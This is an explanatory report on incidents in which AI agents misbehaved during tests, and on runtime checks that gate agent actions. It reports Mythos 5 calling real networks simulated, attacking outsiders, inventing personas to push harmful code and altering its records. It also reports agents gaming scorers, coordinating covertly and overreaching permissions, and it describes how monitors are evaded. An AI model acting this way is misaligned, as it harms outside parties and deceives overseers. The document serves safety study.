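Anthropic also searched the model's activations for signs of unstated doubt that the environment was simulated. Mythos 5 explicitly called the environment simulated in 234 actions. In 44 of these, a tool that translates activations into words produced a description of a real environment. Such tools sometimes produce false details, and Anthropic treats the result as weak evidence that the model's statements did not match its internal state.

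### A reminder of scope, and the turns after it

Anthropic suspected that Mythos 5 continued its harmful actions partly because it was already on that course. To test this, researchers inserted a user message at points near those actions, stating that only the systems named in the task were in scope and that the model should not touch any others. Without the message, the model never stopped. It stopped in 90% of replays when the message was the last thing in its context, 55% when one turn of its own activity followed the message, 45% after two turns and 40% after three. The researchers found the same pattern in the other two incidents they studied in depth.

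This is some of the best evidence for applying a policy repeatedly. The same words worked much better immediately before an action than three turns earlier, so a harness that repeated them before every model call would probably work better than one that stated them once. A 40-token reminder before each of the run's 1,881 actions would add only about 75,000 tokens.

But each replay tested only one reminder, and a model might learn to ignore a message it sees repeatedly. Even if the model kept paying attention, the effect of a second reminder would depend on why the first failed in 10% of runs. If those failures were random, a second reminder would stop 90% of the remaining runs, leaving 1%. If they came from situations in which the model reliably reasons its way around the rule, a second reminder would achieve little. The experiment also measured only whether the model stopped immediately.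 It didn't measure whether the model stayed stopped or how often such a message would interrupt legitimate work.

The decline from 90% to 40% should also be interpreted with care. The turns between the reminder and the replay seem to have come from the original record, in which the model received no reminder. If so, the edited context showed the model reading a rule and continuing despite it, which may have made it easier to continue again. In a live run, most copies would have stopped before those turns.

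The experiment also doesn't show how well a rule in the original prompt would have worked, because that prompt contained no statement of scope. Anthropic thought in July that a clear one would probably have kept Claude off the internet. It now advises outside testers to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims about the environment. An instruction applies whether or not the connection works, so the model has no false claim to explain away.

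A reminder is still only text, and like the system prompts that Kaptein and colleagues criticised, it cannot block an action.

### Permission, and a way to give up

Opus 4.7 wrote that it had found a real website, but assumed that the company was part of the exercise because the names matched and the site was reachable. In unmodified replays, it engaged with the site about 69% of the time. Adding a registration record for a business that had existed for years barely changed the rate, to 67%. A banner on the site forbidding access reduced it to 23%, and in nearly all of those cases the model only read the site, without changing anything or trying to get past security. A firmer note in the user's message reduced the rate to zero.

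When researchers asked Opus 4.7 whether it had permission, it answered yes 75% of the time. When they then asked who had granted it, it answered every time that nobody had. A one-line statement that the server was real stopped Mythos 5, but it probably would not have stopped Opus 4.7, which already had that information and was instead missing the fact that it had no permission.

The internal research model did investigate whether its network was real, but reached the wrong conclusion. When researchers replayed that part of the run, it made the same mistake 75% of the time. When they gave it the option to abandon a broken task without penalty, it did so in every replay, within four turns of discovering that its target was gone. The early version of Opus 4.6 had tried to quit, but a fault in Anthropic's software made the command fail. It tried to give up seven more times during the run.

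### What training may have taught

Anthropic has found no single cause, but it suspects that reward hacking, which means earning a reward in training without doing the task as intended, contributed. If a flawed task can't be done honestly, only attempts that cheat earn a reward, so training makes cheating more likely. In April 2026 Anthropic froze changes to its training tasks for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the task collections it was using for faults like this.

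To see what such flaws can do, Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 sets of tasks that it knew were open to cheating. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment and attacked outside companies. Before this training, it had done nothing as severe. In a later simulation based on the OpenAI incident, a version of Opus 4.8 trained to cheat carried out the attack in 38% of runs, while none of eight ordinary Claude models did. This is good evidence that reward hacking can lead to such behaviour, but not that it did so in Mythos 5.

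A simpler explanation for the habit of calling things simulated may be that the model learned it in training. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model excused a reckless or dishonest act on the grounds that the website was not real, and the training websites were in fact mock-ups. A model that has met mostly simulations may guess that it is in another one whenever it is unsure, and that guess is wrong on the real internet. However, the behaviour became rarer over Mythos 5's training, so training does not seem to have rewarded it consistently.

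Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, only one of which practised accepting failure when a legitimate obstacle made a task impossible. Employees found the other version much more usable, and it did only slightly worse on alignment tests, so Anthropic released that one. It has since concluded that leaving out the practice was a mistake. In a later experiment, a version with more such training averaged 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, compared with 4.1 for Mythos 5. OpenAI had made a similar decision with GPT-4o a year earlier, when it gave more weight to people's preference for one version than to a faint warning.

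### Newer models in a simulated repeat

Anthropic rebuilt parts of the incidents as simulations in which the only solution to an exercise lay outside its stated scope. It then counted the runs in which a model took at least one severely harmful action, such as faking an identity or breaking into an outsider's system. Out of 150 runs, Mythos 5 did so in 82%, Opus 5 in 31% and Mythos 5.1 in 33%.

This is an improvement on Mythos 5, as Anthropic says, but not on the older Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, which scored 21% and 22%. Mythos 5 therefore looks like an exception. The trend is clearer in programming tasks that a model could not finish without testing the boundary of its environment. Opus 4.6 tried to cross the boundary in 56% of runs, Mythos 5 in 59%, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none.

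Anthropic advises against reading the percentages as rates for ordinary use. An automated auditor tried to provoke bad behaviour, and nobody knows how often impossible tasks or unclear permissions arise in real work. In every harmful run by Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, the model's output correctly described the situation as simulated. These models might behave better on a real network, although Mythos 5's output wrongly described its network as simulated.

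### Agents that used what other agents had left

In the same month, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a case in which it had deliberately given its agents internet access so that they could download tools, so a false statement about the network can't explain what happened. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models, again with the developers' hacking classifiers switched off. In ten of those runs, agents took 19 actions against real people or organisations outside the exercise. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35.

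In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get harmful code into a public software project. It invented several people and used them to press the project's maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. When someone questioned the code in public, Mythos 5 edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Anthropic called this behaviour severe overreach and dishonesty, and that it had found no attempt to hide evidence in its own four incidents. AISI found no resulting harm, but wrote that in several cases harm had been narrowly avoided and that avoiding it had depended on human vigilance.

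Some prompts in these runs wrongly led the agent to think that no legitimate solution existed. This can't fully explain the misbehaviour, because agents also misbehaved in other runs where they had everything they needed.

One agent also left public messages offering to work with others on the same exercise, and instructions for reusing the accounts it had created. Later agents found and used these. The first agent's actions therefore affected the conditions in which later agents ran, although AISI had started each run separately.

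OpenAI's tests in July showed the same thing on a much larger scale. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes agents that were supposed to work alone but left one another messages in an internal service for software packages. They also used that service to reach the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents on the message board and 700 in the attack. Of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, 93% were among the 198, out of 898 in the test, that OpenAI's models had never solved. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scoring program worked so that they could deceive it.

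Agents could also weaken one another's restraint. One agent recognised that an attack on Hugging Face's systems would be unauthorised and paused. Another then posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline. Such a message works much like a prompt injection, except that no human attacker wrote it. OpenAI lists four causes of the incident: reward hacking, persistence at seemingly impossible tasks, unauthorised communication, and agents adopting one another's goals.

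On October 23, Anthropic and AISI each published a further analysis of the British case. Both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model tested, but they disagreed about why newer models had behaved better, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The newer models may have been trained better, or they may have recognised the test, in which case the improvement might not carry over to real work.

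### Milder cases outside the hacking exercises

Anthropic considers behaviour like that in its four incidents unlikely in ordinary use, but its next report showed that a milder form also occurred outside hacking exercises. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026) describes cases in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website, reached data that required a fee or an access token, exploited a basic flaw to run commands on a server, and got around the limits of its own web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies.

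Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal effects and were much less severe than the earlier incidents. It has nevertheless cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026). That removes the danger to outsiders, but Anthropic can no longer observe in these tests how Claude behaves on real websites.

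### Which checks would have stopped the runs

Anthropic applied several of its checks to the records of the three incidents it had studied in depth.

| Check | Mythos 5 | Internal research model | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking classifiers from released models | Would have blocked it | Would have blocked it | Would have blocked it |
| Action check from Claude Code, share of actions denied | 66% | 7% | 55% |
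| New live monitor for test environments | Catches such behaviour | Catches such behaviour | Catches such behaviour |

The hacking classifiers would have stopped each run within its first 7,000 tokens, during the instructions for the exercise. Their results look perfect, but no exercise would have taken place, and Anthropic would have learned nothing about what the models could do.

The action check comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and evaluates each tool call before it runs. It would probably have prevented the harm in the Opus 4.7 case, because that model generally stopped its attack after a block. Mythos 5 often tried something similar and was blocked again. The check failed on the internal research model, possibly because the run closely resembled a normal exercise, which Anthropic had set the check to allow. The same commands can break into a practice computer or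 a company's computer. To distinguish the two, a check needs a record of which computers belong to the exercise, and nobody had written one.

Anthropic built the live monitor after the incidents. It looks for attempts to leave a test environment and for unexpected internet access, blocks the action, ends the run and alerts a person. It only has to judge where the agent is, not whether an attack is legitimate. But a false alarm also ends the run, which could waste 30 hours of work. A different monitor, which reviews records after a run, would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning persuaded it that nothing real was at stake. The records themselves can also be unreliable. Wijk and colleagues found that OpenAI's agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts they examined.

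The easiest way to prevent Anthropic's four incidents would have been to confirm before each run that the internet connection was closed. This check happens once per run and involves no inference step. Testers can also confirm in advance that the exercise is solvable and give the model a working way to quit.

AISI's agents needed to download tools, so a closed connection would not have suited its tests. AISI is now building network controls that allow some connections and refuse others, and AISI (2026) holds that a test environment must prevent harm however the model behaves. OpenAI already had a restriction of this sort. It had disabled internet access for its agents but left them one internal service for installing software, and they got out through it. This restriction, like the list of permitted sites that failed to contain the EchoLeak email, depended on the security of what it let through.

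## Checking every action before it runs

The Claude Code check that Anthropic applied to its test records evaluates an agent's tool calls before they run. Security engineers built programs of this kind decades before language models were connected to email accounts, and worked out which rules such programs can enforce.

### What a monitor can enforce

In 1972, in a planning study for the US Air Force, James Anderson described the reference monitor, a component that checks each attempt by a program to use a protected resource. In 1975, Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out the principle of complete mediation, which requires a system to check every access. Both ideas can be applied without understanding the program, even if it is faulty or hostile, as long as it can reach the resource only through the monitor. This makes them suitable for language models, whose reasoning nobody can fully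 inspect.

Fred Schneider showed in 2000 that such monitors have a limit. Suppose a monitor observes a single run up to the present moment and can do nothing except halt it. It can then enforce at most what computer scientists call safety properties, a narrower term than it sounds. A rule is a safety property if every breach happens at a definite point, after which nothing can make the run acceptable again. In symbols, if a run σ breaks the rule, then

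for some i, every run that begins with σ₁ … σᵢ also breaks the rule.

"Never delete the customer database" is a safety property because the deletion itself breaks the rule. "Answer every customer eventually" is not a safety property, because the agent could still reply however long a customer has waited. A monitor that halts a run to enforce the second rule may therefore stop an agent that would have complied.

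Rules about long-run frequencies fail the same test, because no breach of them is ever final. For example, a rule might say that, over the long run, at most 1% of a chatbot's replies may be flattering. If the first reply flatters, the rate is 100%, but 99 frank replies bring it down to 1%. A monitor can enforce a fixed cap of 50 emails a day by counting, because the 51st email breaks the limit for good.

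The monitor cannot enforce rules about many users because it observes one run at a time. If a bank must approve equally qualified men and women at the same rate, no single approval or refusal breaks the rule. Similarly, no single false alarm breaks a hospital's requirement that one sepsis alarm in five be right. A company can pool its runs in one log and act when the totals look wrong, as Waymo does with its alert for dead traffic signals. But since no particular action broke the rule, the company has to withdraw a model or change a service.

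A monitor that can only halt an agent can't even enforce all safety properties. *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (Joshi, Finin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a compliance officer who must log any reading of regulated data within 60 seconds. If 61 seconds pass without an entry, the rule has definitely been broken. The monitor can't stop time from passing, and halting the agent only ensures that it never writes the entry. The paper's prototype permits the action, passes the duty on to the agent and raises an alarm if the agent misses the deadline. This does more than Schneider's monitor, but it still can't guarantee that the agent complies.

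### A file, an email and their order

A rule about the order of events can be a safety property. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* gives an example much like the database leak described by Kaptein and colleagues, but with a confidential file instead of a database. Suppose a company forbids its agent to send outside email after reading the company's salary file. Two runs can then contain the same two actions, but only the run in which the agent reads the file before sending the email breaks the rule.

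| Run | First action | Second action | Correct decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Email a client | Read the salary file | Allow both |
| B | Read the salary file | Email a client | Allow the reading, block the email |

A check that examines only the proposed action receives the same email in both runs, so it must allow both or block both. Allowing them can leak the salaries in run B, while blocking them keeps a legitimate message from reaching the client in run A. Examining the email more carefully would not help if the two messages were identical, or if the agent had disguised the salaries as something else.

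The check needs a record of the past, though a very small one will do. Let r = 0 at the start, and set r = 1 when the agent reads the salary file. The rule is then

allow an outside email only if r = 0.

In run A, the email goes out before the reading, while r is still 0. In run B, the reading comes first and sets r to 1, so the check blocks the email.

However, r never returns to 0, so an agent that reads the salary file at nine in the morning still can't email a client at four in the afternoon about an unrelated delivery. To avoid wrongly blocking that email, the check has to use a record of what influenced it as well as what came before it.

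### How FORGE tracks what influenced an action

Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, built a monitor called FORGE that does this. It uses policies in Datalog, a language from database research made up of if-then rules about facts. A rule can refer to itself, so it can follow a chain of influence of any length. Put into plainer notation, one of their policies looks like this:

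- secret(e) if e is the content of a confidential file
- secret(e) if e depends on an earlier event d, and secret(d)
- untrusted(e) by the same two rules, starting from outside documents
- deny(a) if a sends something outside the company, and both secret(a) and untrusted(a) hold

Datalog evaluation also always finishes and gives a single answer, which a check needs if an agent is waiting for it.

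While the agent works, FORGE records each message, tool call and result as an event and links it to the events that may have influenced it. Suppose a user asks for a summary of a supplier's document in which someone has planted instructions to send internal data to an outside address. The agent reads the document, then reads a confidential file, then asks to send an email. FORGE holds the email until it has recorded everything that led up to the request. The email depends on the confidential file, which makes it secret, and on the supplier's document, which makes it untrusted, so FORGE blocks it and sends the agent the reason. FORGE would have allowed the email if the agent had read only the supplier's document.

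A denial overrides any permission. If a rule permits an action and none denies it, the action runs. If no rule applies, FORGE follows a default the operator has chosen.

FORGE makes the conservative assumption that everything in a model's context may have affected the model's next message. For a single agent with one growing context, the first two rules therefore give much the same answer as the simple record r, because every message after the agent reads the confidential file is treated as depending on it. Tracking dependencies helps more when several agents work at once. One agent can read the salary file while another emails a client, and if nothing has passed between them, the email contains no secrets from the file.

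Palumbo and colleagues tried FORGE on a group of agents that must get a supervisor agent's approval before searching a US government database of drug labels. Without FORGE, the agents made 40 unapproved queries in 15 trials. With it they made none, and they still reached the correct answer in all 15 trials. The average trial took 67.3 seconds with FORGE and 59.4 without it, mostly because agents had to request approval after a refusal and try again. FORGE's decisions took well under a millisecond in a separate test.

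Checking actions can leave many more tasks unfinished. The table shows how an agent based on GPT-4o performed on AgentDojo, the test that pairs ordinary tasks with an attacker's goals. In every row, the software also repeated the user's request after each batch of tool results.

| Additional defence | Ordinary tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.7% | 14.1% |
| Limiting the agent to tools chosen in advance | 73.4% | 3.1% |
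| FORGE, no consequential action after reading untrusted text | 33.2% | 0.6% |
| FORGE, rules about what the user asked for and where each target came from | 62.5% | 0.9% |

Both FORGE policies ran on the same monitor, so the 29-point gap between them comes from their rules. The stricter policy blocks a payment if the agent has read an untrusted web page. The more detailed one checks whether the user requested the payment and whether the account number came from an acceptable source. Its task completion rate was 11 points lower than that of the much simpler limit on tools, but it stopped about two more attacks in every hundred. Whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how much harm a successful attack would do.

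### Fixed rules, a second model, or both

FORGE checks each action against fixed rules. Persuasion can't win an exception to these rules, and the same facts always produce the same decision. But someone has to write the rules, and even a small error in one will recur every time the same facts come up. The alternative is to have a second language model judge the action. It can interpret vague requests, but it can also misread them.

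*POLICYGUIDE* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) compared these approaches on the airline part of τ²-bench, a test in which an agent plays a customer-service representative with a written policy. Some tasks require it to refuse a forbidden change and others to make a permitted one. All the agents used GPT-5.4.

| Check | Forbidden changes handled correctly | Permitted changes handled correctly |
|---|---|---|
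| None | 86.5% | 43.3% |
| ToolGuard, fixed code for each tool | 96.9% | 21.2% |
| PolicyGuard, a second model for each change | 100% | 44.2% |
| PolicyGuide, a second model that follows the whole procedure | 97.9% | 58.7% |

The fixed code prevented most forbidden changes but halved the number of permitted ones that the agent completed. PolicyGuard did better on both measures. PolicyGuide, the system Kang and colleagues built, tells the agent which step of the procedure comes next, so it improves the agent's work as well as checking it. But it is a weaker barrier, because an agent that ignores the advice and immediately repeats a blocked change can make that change.

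A second model can be too strict or too lenient depending on what it reads. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) had models judge conversations from the same benchmark, 11 of which contained a forbidden change to the database. GPT-5.6 Sol approved 6 of the 11 when it didn't have the airline's or shop's policy document. Given the document, it caught all 11 but also failed 40 of 55 conversations that human annotators considered entirely correct. The model judged these conversations after they had ended, but one that blocked actions on the same basis would stop a great deal of legitimate work.

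*ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) combines the two approaches. It uses a language model only to answer narrow questions, such as whether an address in a tool call came from untrusted text. Fixed rules then make the decision. Before deployment, a solver program searches every combination of answers for one that the rules would allow even though it breaks a stated security condition. The solver can prove that the rules are consistent with those conditions, but not that the model will answer the questions correctly when an agent is running.

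AgentDyn is a benchmark in which the agent must often follow legitimate instructions from outside material. Without a defence, an agent based on DeepSeek V4 Pro completed 76.7% of tasks, and 8.6% of attacks succeeded. With ActGov, it completed 60.0% of tasks, and 0.7% of attacks succeeded. Progent, which restricts tool calls by fixed privileges, cut successful attacks to 1.4% but also cut task completion to 21.7%. With CaMeL, which separates trusted instructions from untrusted data, no attacks succeeded, but the agent completed no tasks.

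ActGov had an advantage in this comparison because Zhang and colleagues had refined its rules, with human review, on other attacks from the same benchmark. When they applied rules developed on AgentDojo to AgentDyn, no attack succeeded, but the agent completed only 10% of its tasks. This shows that rules can suffer from distribution shift too. These refused nearly everything unfamiliar, which is safer than allowing it but would probably lead users to switch them off.

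### Claude Code's auto mode

Claude Code originally asked its user to approve each command or file change. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users approved 93% of these requests, and that many stopped paying attention. Auto mode replaces most of the requests with checks by fixed rules and a second model.

Fixed rules let some actions through at once, such as reading files and searching text. Edits inside the project folder also go ahead, because programmers can review and undo them. Most other actions, including commands and web requests, go to a classifier. Its first stage answers only yes or no and leans towards blocking. If the first stage flags an action, a second stage reasons through it before deciding.

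The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results its tools returned. An agent therefore can't talk the classifier into approving an action, and instructions planted in a web page never reach the classifier. This also hides some useful facts from the classifier. If an agent tries to cancel "job abc123", the classifier can't tell whether a search returned that name or the agent made it up.

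On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's employees, the first stage alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and the two stages together blocked 0.4%. Together they missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to steal data, and 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what its user wanted. With so few real cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks Claude to "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes) has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

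Auto mode looks better when compared with human reviewers. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study in which a research firm had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent and replaced one approval request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode blocked 89% of them. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 requests. They were not working on their own code and had nothing to lose, so the study probably understates how careful a programmer would be with a real project. But this is unlikely to explain the whole gap, and the decline within sessions supports Kaptein and colleagues' warning about reviewers who approve requests without reading them.

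*Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, besthub.dev's secondhand summary of a stress test, gives less favourable figures. Auto mode missed 81% of actions that exceeded the agent's authority and blocked 19.8% of the acceptable ones. Some of the missed actions were of a kind that never goes to the classifier, but auto mode still missed 70.3% of the unauthorised actions that should have gone to it. The test covered only 253 actions, and Claude Opus made the initial judgements about which were acceptable. It is weak evidence about everyday use, but it suggests that the 17% figure may not hold beyond the collection of cases it came from.

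### Gates that helped and gates that did not

Blocking an action does not ensure that the agent does the right thing next, so researchers also measure whether checks improve the final result. In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) added four small programs, which they call gates, to an airline agent on τ²-bench. One gate looks up a booking in the database and blocks its cancellation unless the fare, timing and insurance allow it. The airline's own cancellation tool will cancel any existing booking without checking these conditions.

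With the gates, an agent based on GPT-4o mini succeeded in 42.0% of attempts, up from 29.6%. A second round with new random seeds and three times as many attempts gave almost the same gain. The gain was concentrated in tasks where a gate had blocked an action. Success in those tasks rose from 13.8% to 33.1%. Nearly all of the gain came from the cancellation gate, which was right all 161 times it fired. Another gate was right only 5% of the time, but a company that looked only at the overall improvement would have kept both.

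Im ran 2,160 conversations on the same benchmark and found no statistically significant reduction in forbidden changes from the gates. Without gates, agents made such changes in 19.3% of airline conversations and 0.8% of retail ones. With every gate on, the retail results tended to get worse. For GPT-4.1, 17 conversations that had ended correctly without the gates went wrong with them, while 4 improved. After correction for the number of comparisons, this difference could be due to chance.

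Im traced two of the failures to an ordinary software fault. The gates used a language model to judge each change, but the model received only the first 800 characters of each message in the conversation. In one case, the order's status began at character 950. The gate rejected a legitimate request five times because the model could not see the status, and the system then ended the conversation. In the other case, the cut text included the step in which the customer proved who they were.

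These results conflict less than they seem to. Reddy and colleagues' gates were fixed code that read the database directly, whereas Im's relied on a model with incomplete evidence. Im did not repair the fault and rerun the test, so the results give little evidence of how a working gate would have performed. Reddy and colleagues found little benefit in the retail part, where the tools already refuse forbidden changes and leave a gate little to prevent. FORGE shows the same pattern, raising average success from 74.7% to 81.5% in the airline part but only from 86.3% to 87.4% in retail.

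### A thousand steps

The calculation for repeated attacks also applies to an agent's own errors over a long task. If an agent has a 0.1% chance of breaking a policy at each of 1,000 steps, and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one breach is

1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 0.63.

A check that catches 95% of breaches reduces the chance per step to 0.005%, and the total becomes

1 − 0.99995^1000 ≈ 0.05.

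This is the best simple argument for checking every action, but the same formula applies to the check's own mistakes. A check that wrongly blocks 0.1% of harmless actions will interrupt 63% of runs that contain 1,000 of them. At auto mode's published rate of 0.4%, a run of that length would have four false stops on average, and 98% of runs would have at least one. If every false stop ended the run, long tasks would be almost impossible. Anthropic therefore returns each refusal to the agent, which can usually find another way, so a false stop requires only one more attempt.

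The steps in a real run are not independent. Some tasks carry a higher risk throughout, because an attacker has planted something or because the task can't be done as specified. Suppose 10% of runs have a 1% chance of a breach at each step and the rest have none. The average is still 0.1% per step, but only about 10% of runs contain a breach, and those runs contain about ten each. Reddy and colleagues' results show this kind of clustering. If every attempt had an independent 29.6% chance of success, an agent would succeed on all five attempts for about 0.2% of tasks, but it did so for 8%.

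One breach can also lead to the next. In Anthropic's replays of its cyber tests, a reminder of the task's scope was much less effective a few turns later, when the context showed the model carrying on regardless.

The check's misses may cluster as well. After three refusals in a row or 20 in a session, auto mode hands control to a person, or ends the run if nobody is available. If verdicts were independent, a 17% miss rate would let at least one of three dangerous attempts through 43% of the time (1 − 0.83³). But similar attempts will often get the same verdict, so repetition helps the agent less when the classifier recognises the danger, but if the classifier can't recognise it, every attempt gets through.

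### Paths around the check

A check covers only the actions that pass through it. If 90% of harmful actions go through a checked tool and the check catches 95% of those, it stops

0.90 × 0.95 ≈ 0.86,

or 86% of the total. Improving the check to perfection would raise this only to 90%. Against an attacker the calculation is too hopeful, since someone who finds the unchecked path will use it every time.

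Palumbo and colleagues make this condition explicit. FORGE guarantees that no forbidden action runs, provided that every relevant action reaches the monitor and the recorded facts are accurate. It doesn't cover programs that open network connections without using the software libraries it watches. On AgentDojo it also didn't check the agent's final written answer, the only place where attacks still had an effect. Im's gates met the first requirement by covering every change to the database, but they failed because the evidence they received was incomplete.

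A check can also break down. If one of Reddy and colleagues' gates crashes, the action goes ahead, so that a programming error cannot block legitimate work. Joshi and colleagues' system refuses the action after any internal error. Refusing seems the better default for a tool that deletes records, but it isn't always safer. Waymo's cars got stuck at dark traffic signals while they waited for an answer.

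### Training, isolation and fewer checks

Some of the best evidence for training comes from a test of auto mode. Anthropic hired Trajectory Labs to try 72 prompt injections ten times each on several programming agents. With auto mode on, none of them worked against Claude. But even without any permission checks, they worked against the latest Claude models only 0.09% of the time on average, so auto mode had almost nothing left to block. GPT-5.6 Sol followed the planted instructions in 19.03% of attempts without checks and 5.83% with OpenAI's equivalent of auto mode. In this test, the choice of model mattered more than the check did. OpenAI has since updated its check, and the test left out the protections in both companies' own browser extensions.

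An agent that resists planted instructions can still do more than its user asked. Anthropic reports that when someone on its staff asked for read-only access to billing data, Claude chose a role with full administrative control of the account. Auto mode blocked the action. Claude made this mistake while carrying out the request, without any attack. Training may also reduce such mistakes, but Anthropic still finds enough of them to want a check.

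Claude Code has a sandbox that isolates the agent's tools in a closed environment, which Anthropic describes as safe but laborious to maintain. Each new ability needs its own configuration, and a task that needs the network breaks the isolation. Limiting an agent's access also makes its actions simpler to check. *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* discusses a purchasing agent that may order only from approved suppliers, a rule that is far easier to enforce if the agent has only purchasing tools.

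Supporters of checking only consequential actions can point out that the systems in this section already work this way. Auto mode lets reading and most editing through unchecked. FORGE records everything but makes decisions only about actions with outside effects or security risks. Joshi and colleagues report that the US agencies CISA and NSA, together with allied cybersecurity agencies, recommend evaluating policy each time an agent invokes a tool, not only when the agent starts. That advice is about actions, so it doesn't support checking every token.

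Sometimes, though, a check on the consequential action comes too late. Kang and colleagues proved that an ideal check keeps an agent to a required procedure only if it runs at every point where the agent could first depart from it. In the telecom part of τ²-bench, an agent must diagnose a fault, tell the customer what to try and confirm the result. The agent often changes nothing itself, which leaves a check on changes with nothing to examine. PolicyGuard, which checks only changes, raised success there from 38.4% to 40.6%, while PolicyGuide raised it to 86.6%. PolicyGuide normally ran once after each message from the customer, not at every step, and that was often enough to catch an agent that had skipped part of the procedure.

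### Which written rules can become checks

Most organisations write their rules as sentences in a document, and many of these rules can't become checks. *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* proposes that a rule is suitable for checking before an action runs if software can observe the relevant facts by then, the rule gives a definite answer, little human judgement is needed, reviewing the action afterwards would be too late, and the delay caused by the check is tolerable. The table applies these criteria to the purchasing agent.

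| Rule | Suitable for a check? | Where to enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Order only from approved suppliers | Yes | Compare the supplier with a list before each order |
| Get human approval above €5,000 | Yes | Hold the order until someone approves it |
| Use only the systems the job requires | Mostly | Limit the agent's credentials, then check each use |
| Rank suppliers fairly and explain the ranking | No | Design the ranking with care and audit it |
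| Keep every change traceable | Partly | Record changes as they happen and review them later |

To turn a sentence into a check, someone also has to specify who is acting, what they are doing and to what, under what condition, what the system should then decide, what record it keeps and who is responsible for the rule. This is easy for "Order only from approved suppliers", but a program cannot test for "Rank suppliers fairly" until people agree on what fairness requires.

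Some rules give a definite answer in most cases but not all. For the remaining cases, *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* adds the option of deferring an action until more information arrives. For example, an agent might try to replace passwords outside the usual maintenance hours, which could be an emergency repair or an intrusion. Deferral suits such a case if a delay would do little harm, but someone still has to resolve the question.

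A language model can translate written rules into Datalog, but Palumbo and colleagues warn that it may leave out a condition or invent one. They recommend checking that each written requirement has a formal rule and that each formal rule has a basis in the text. FORGE enforces the formal rules exactly, including any remaining mistakes.

People may not agree on what a policy means. In Im's study, two annotators read the same policy documents and independently judged whether an agent had complied in each of 120 conversations. They agreed on 65%. After they met and settled on a narrower criterion, based only on the final outcome, they agreed on 74%. Even then, a program that enforced one annotator's reading would have been wrong by the other's standard in about one conversation in four.
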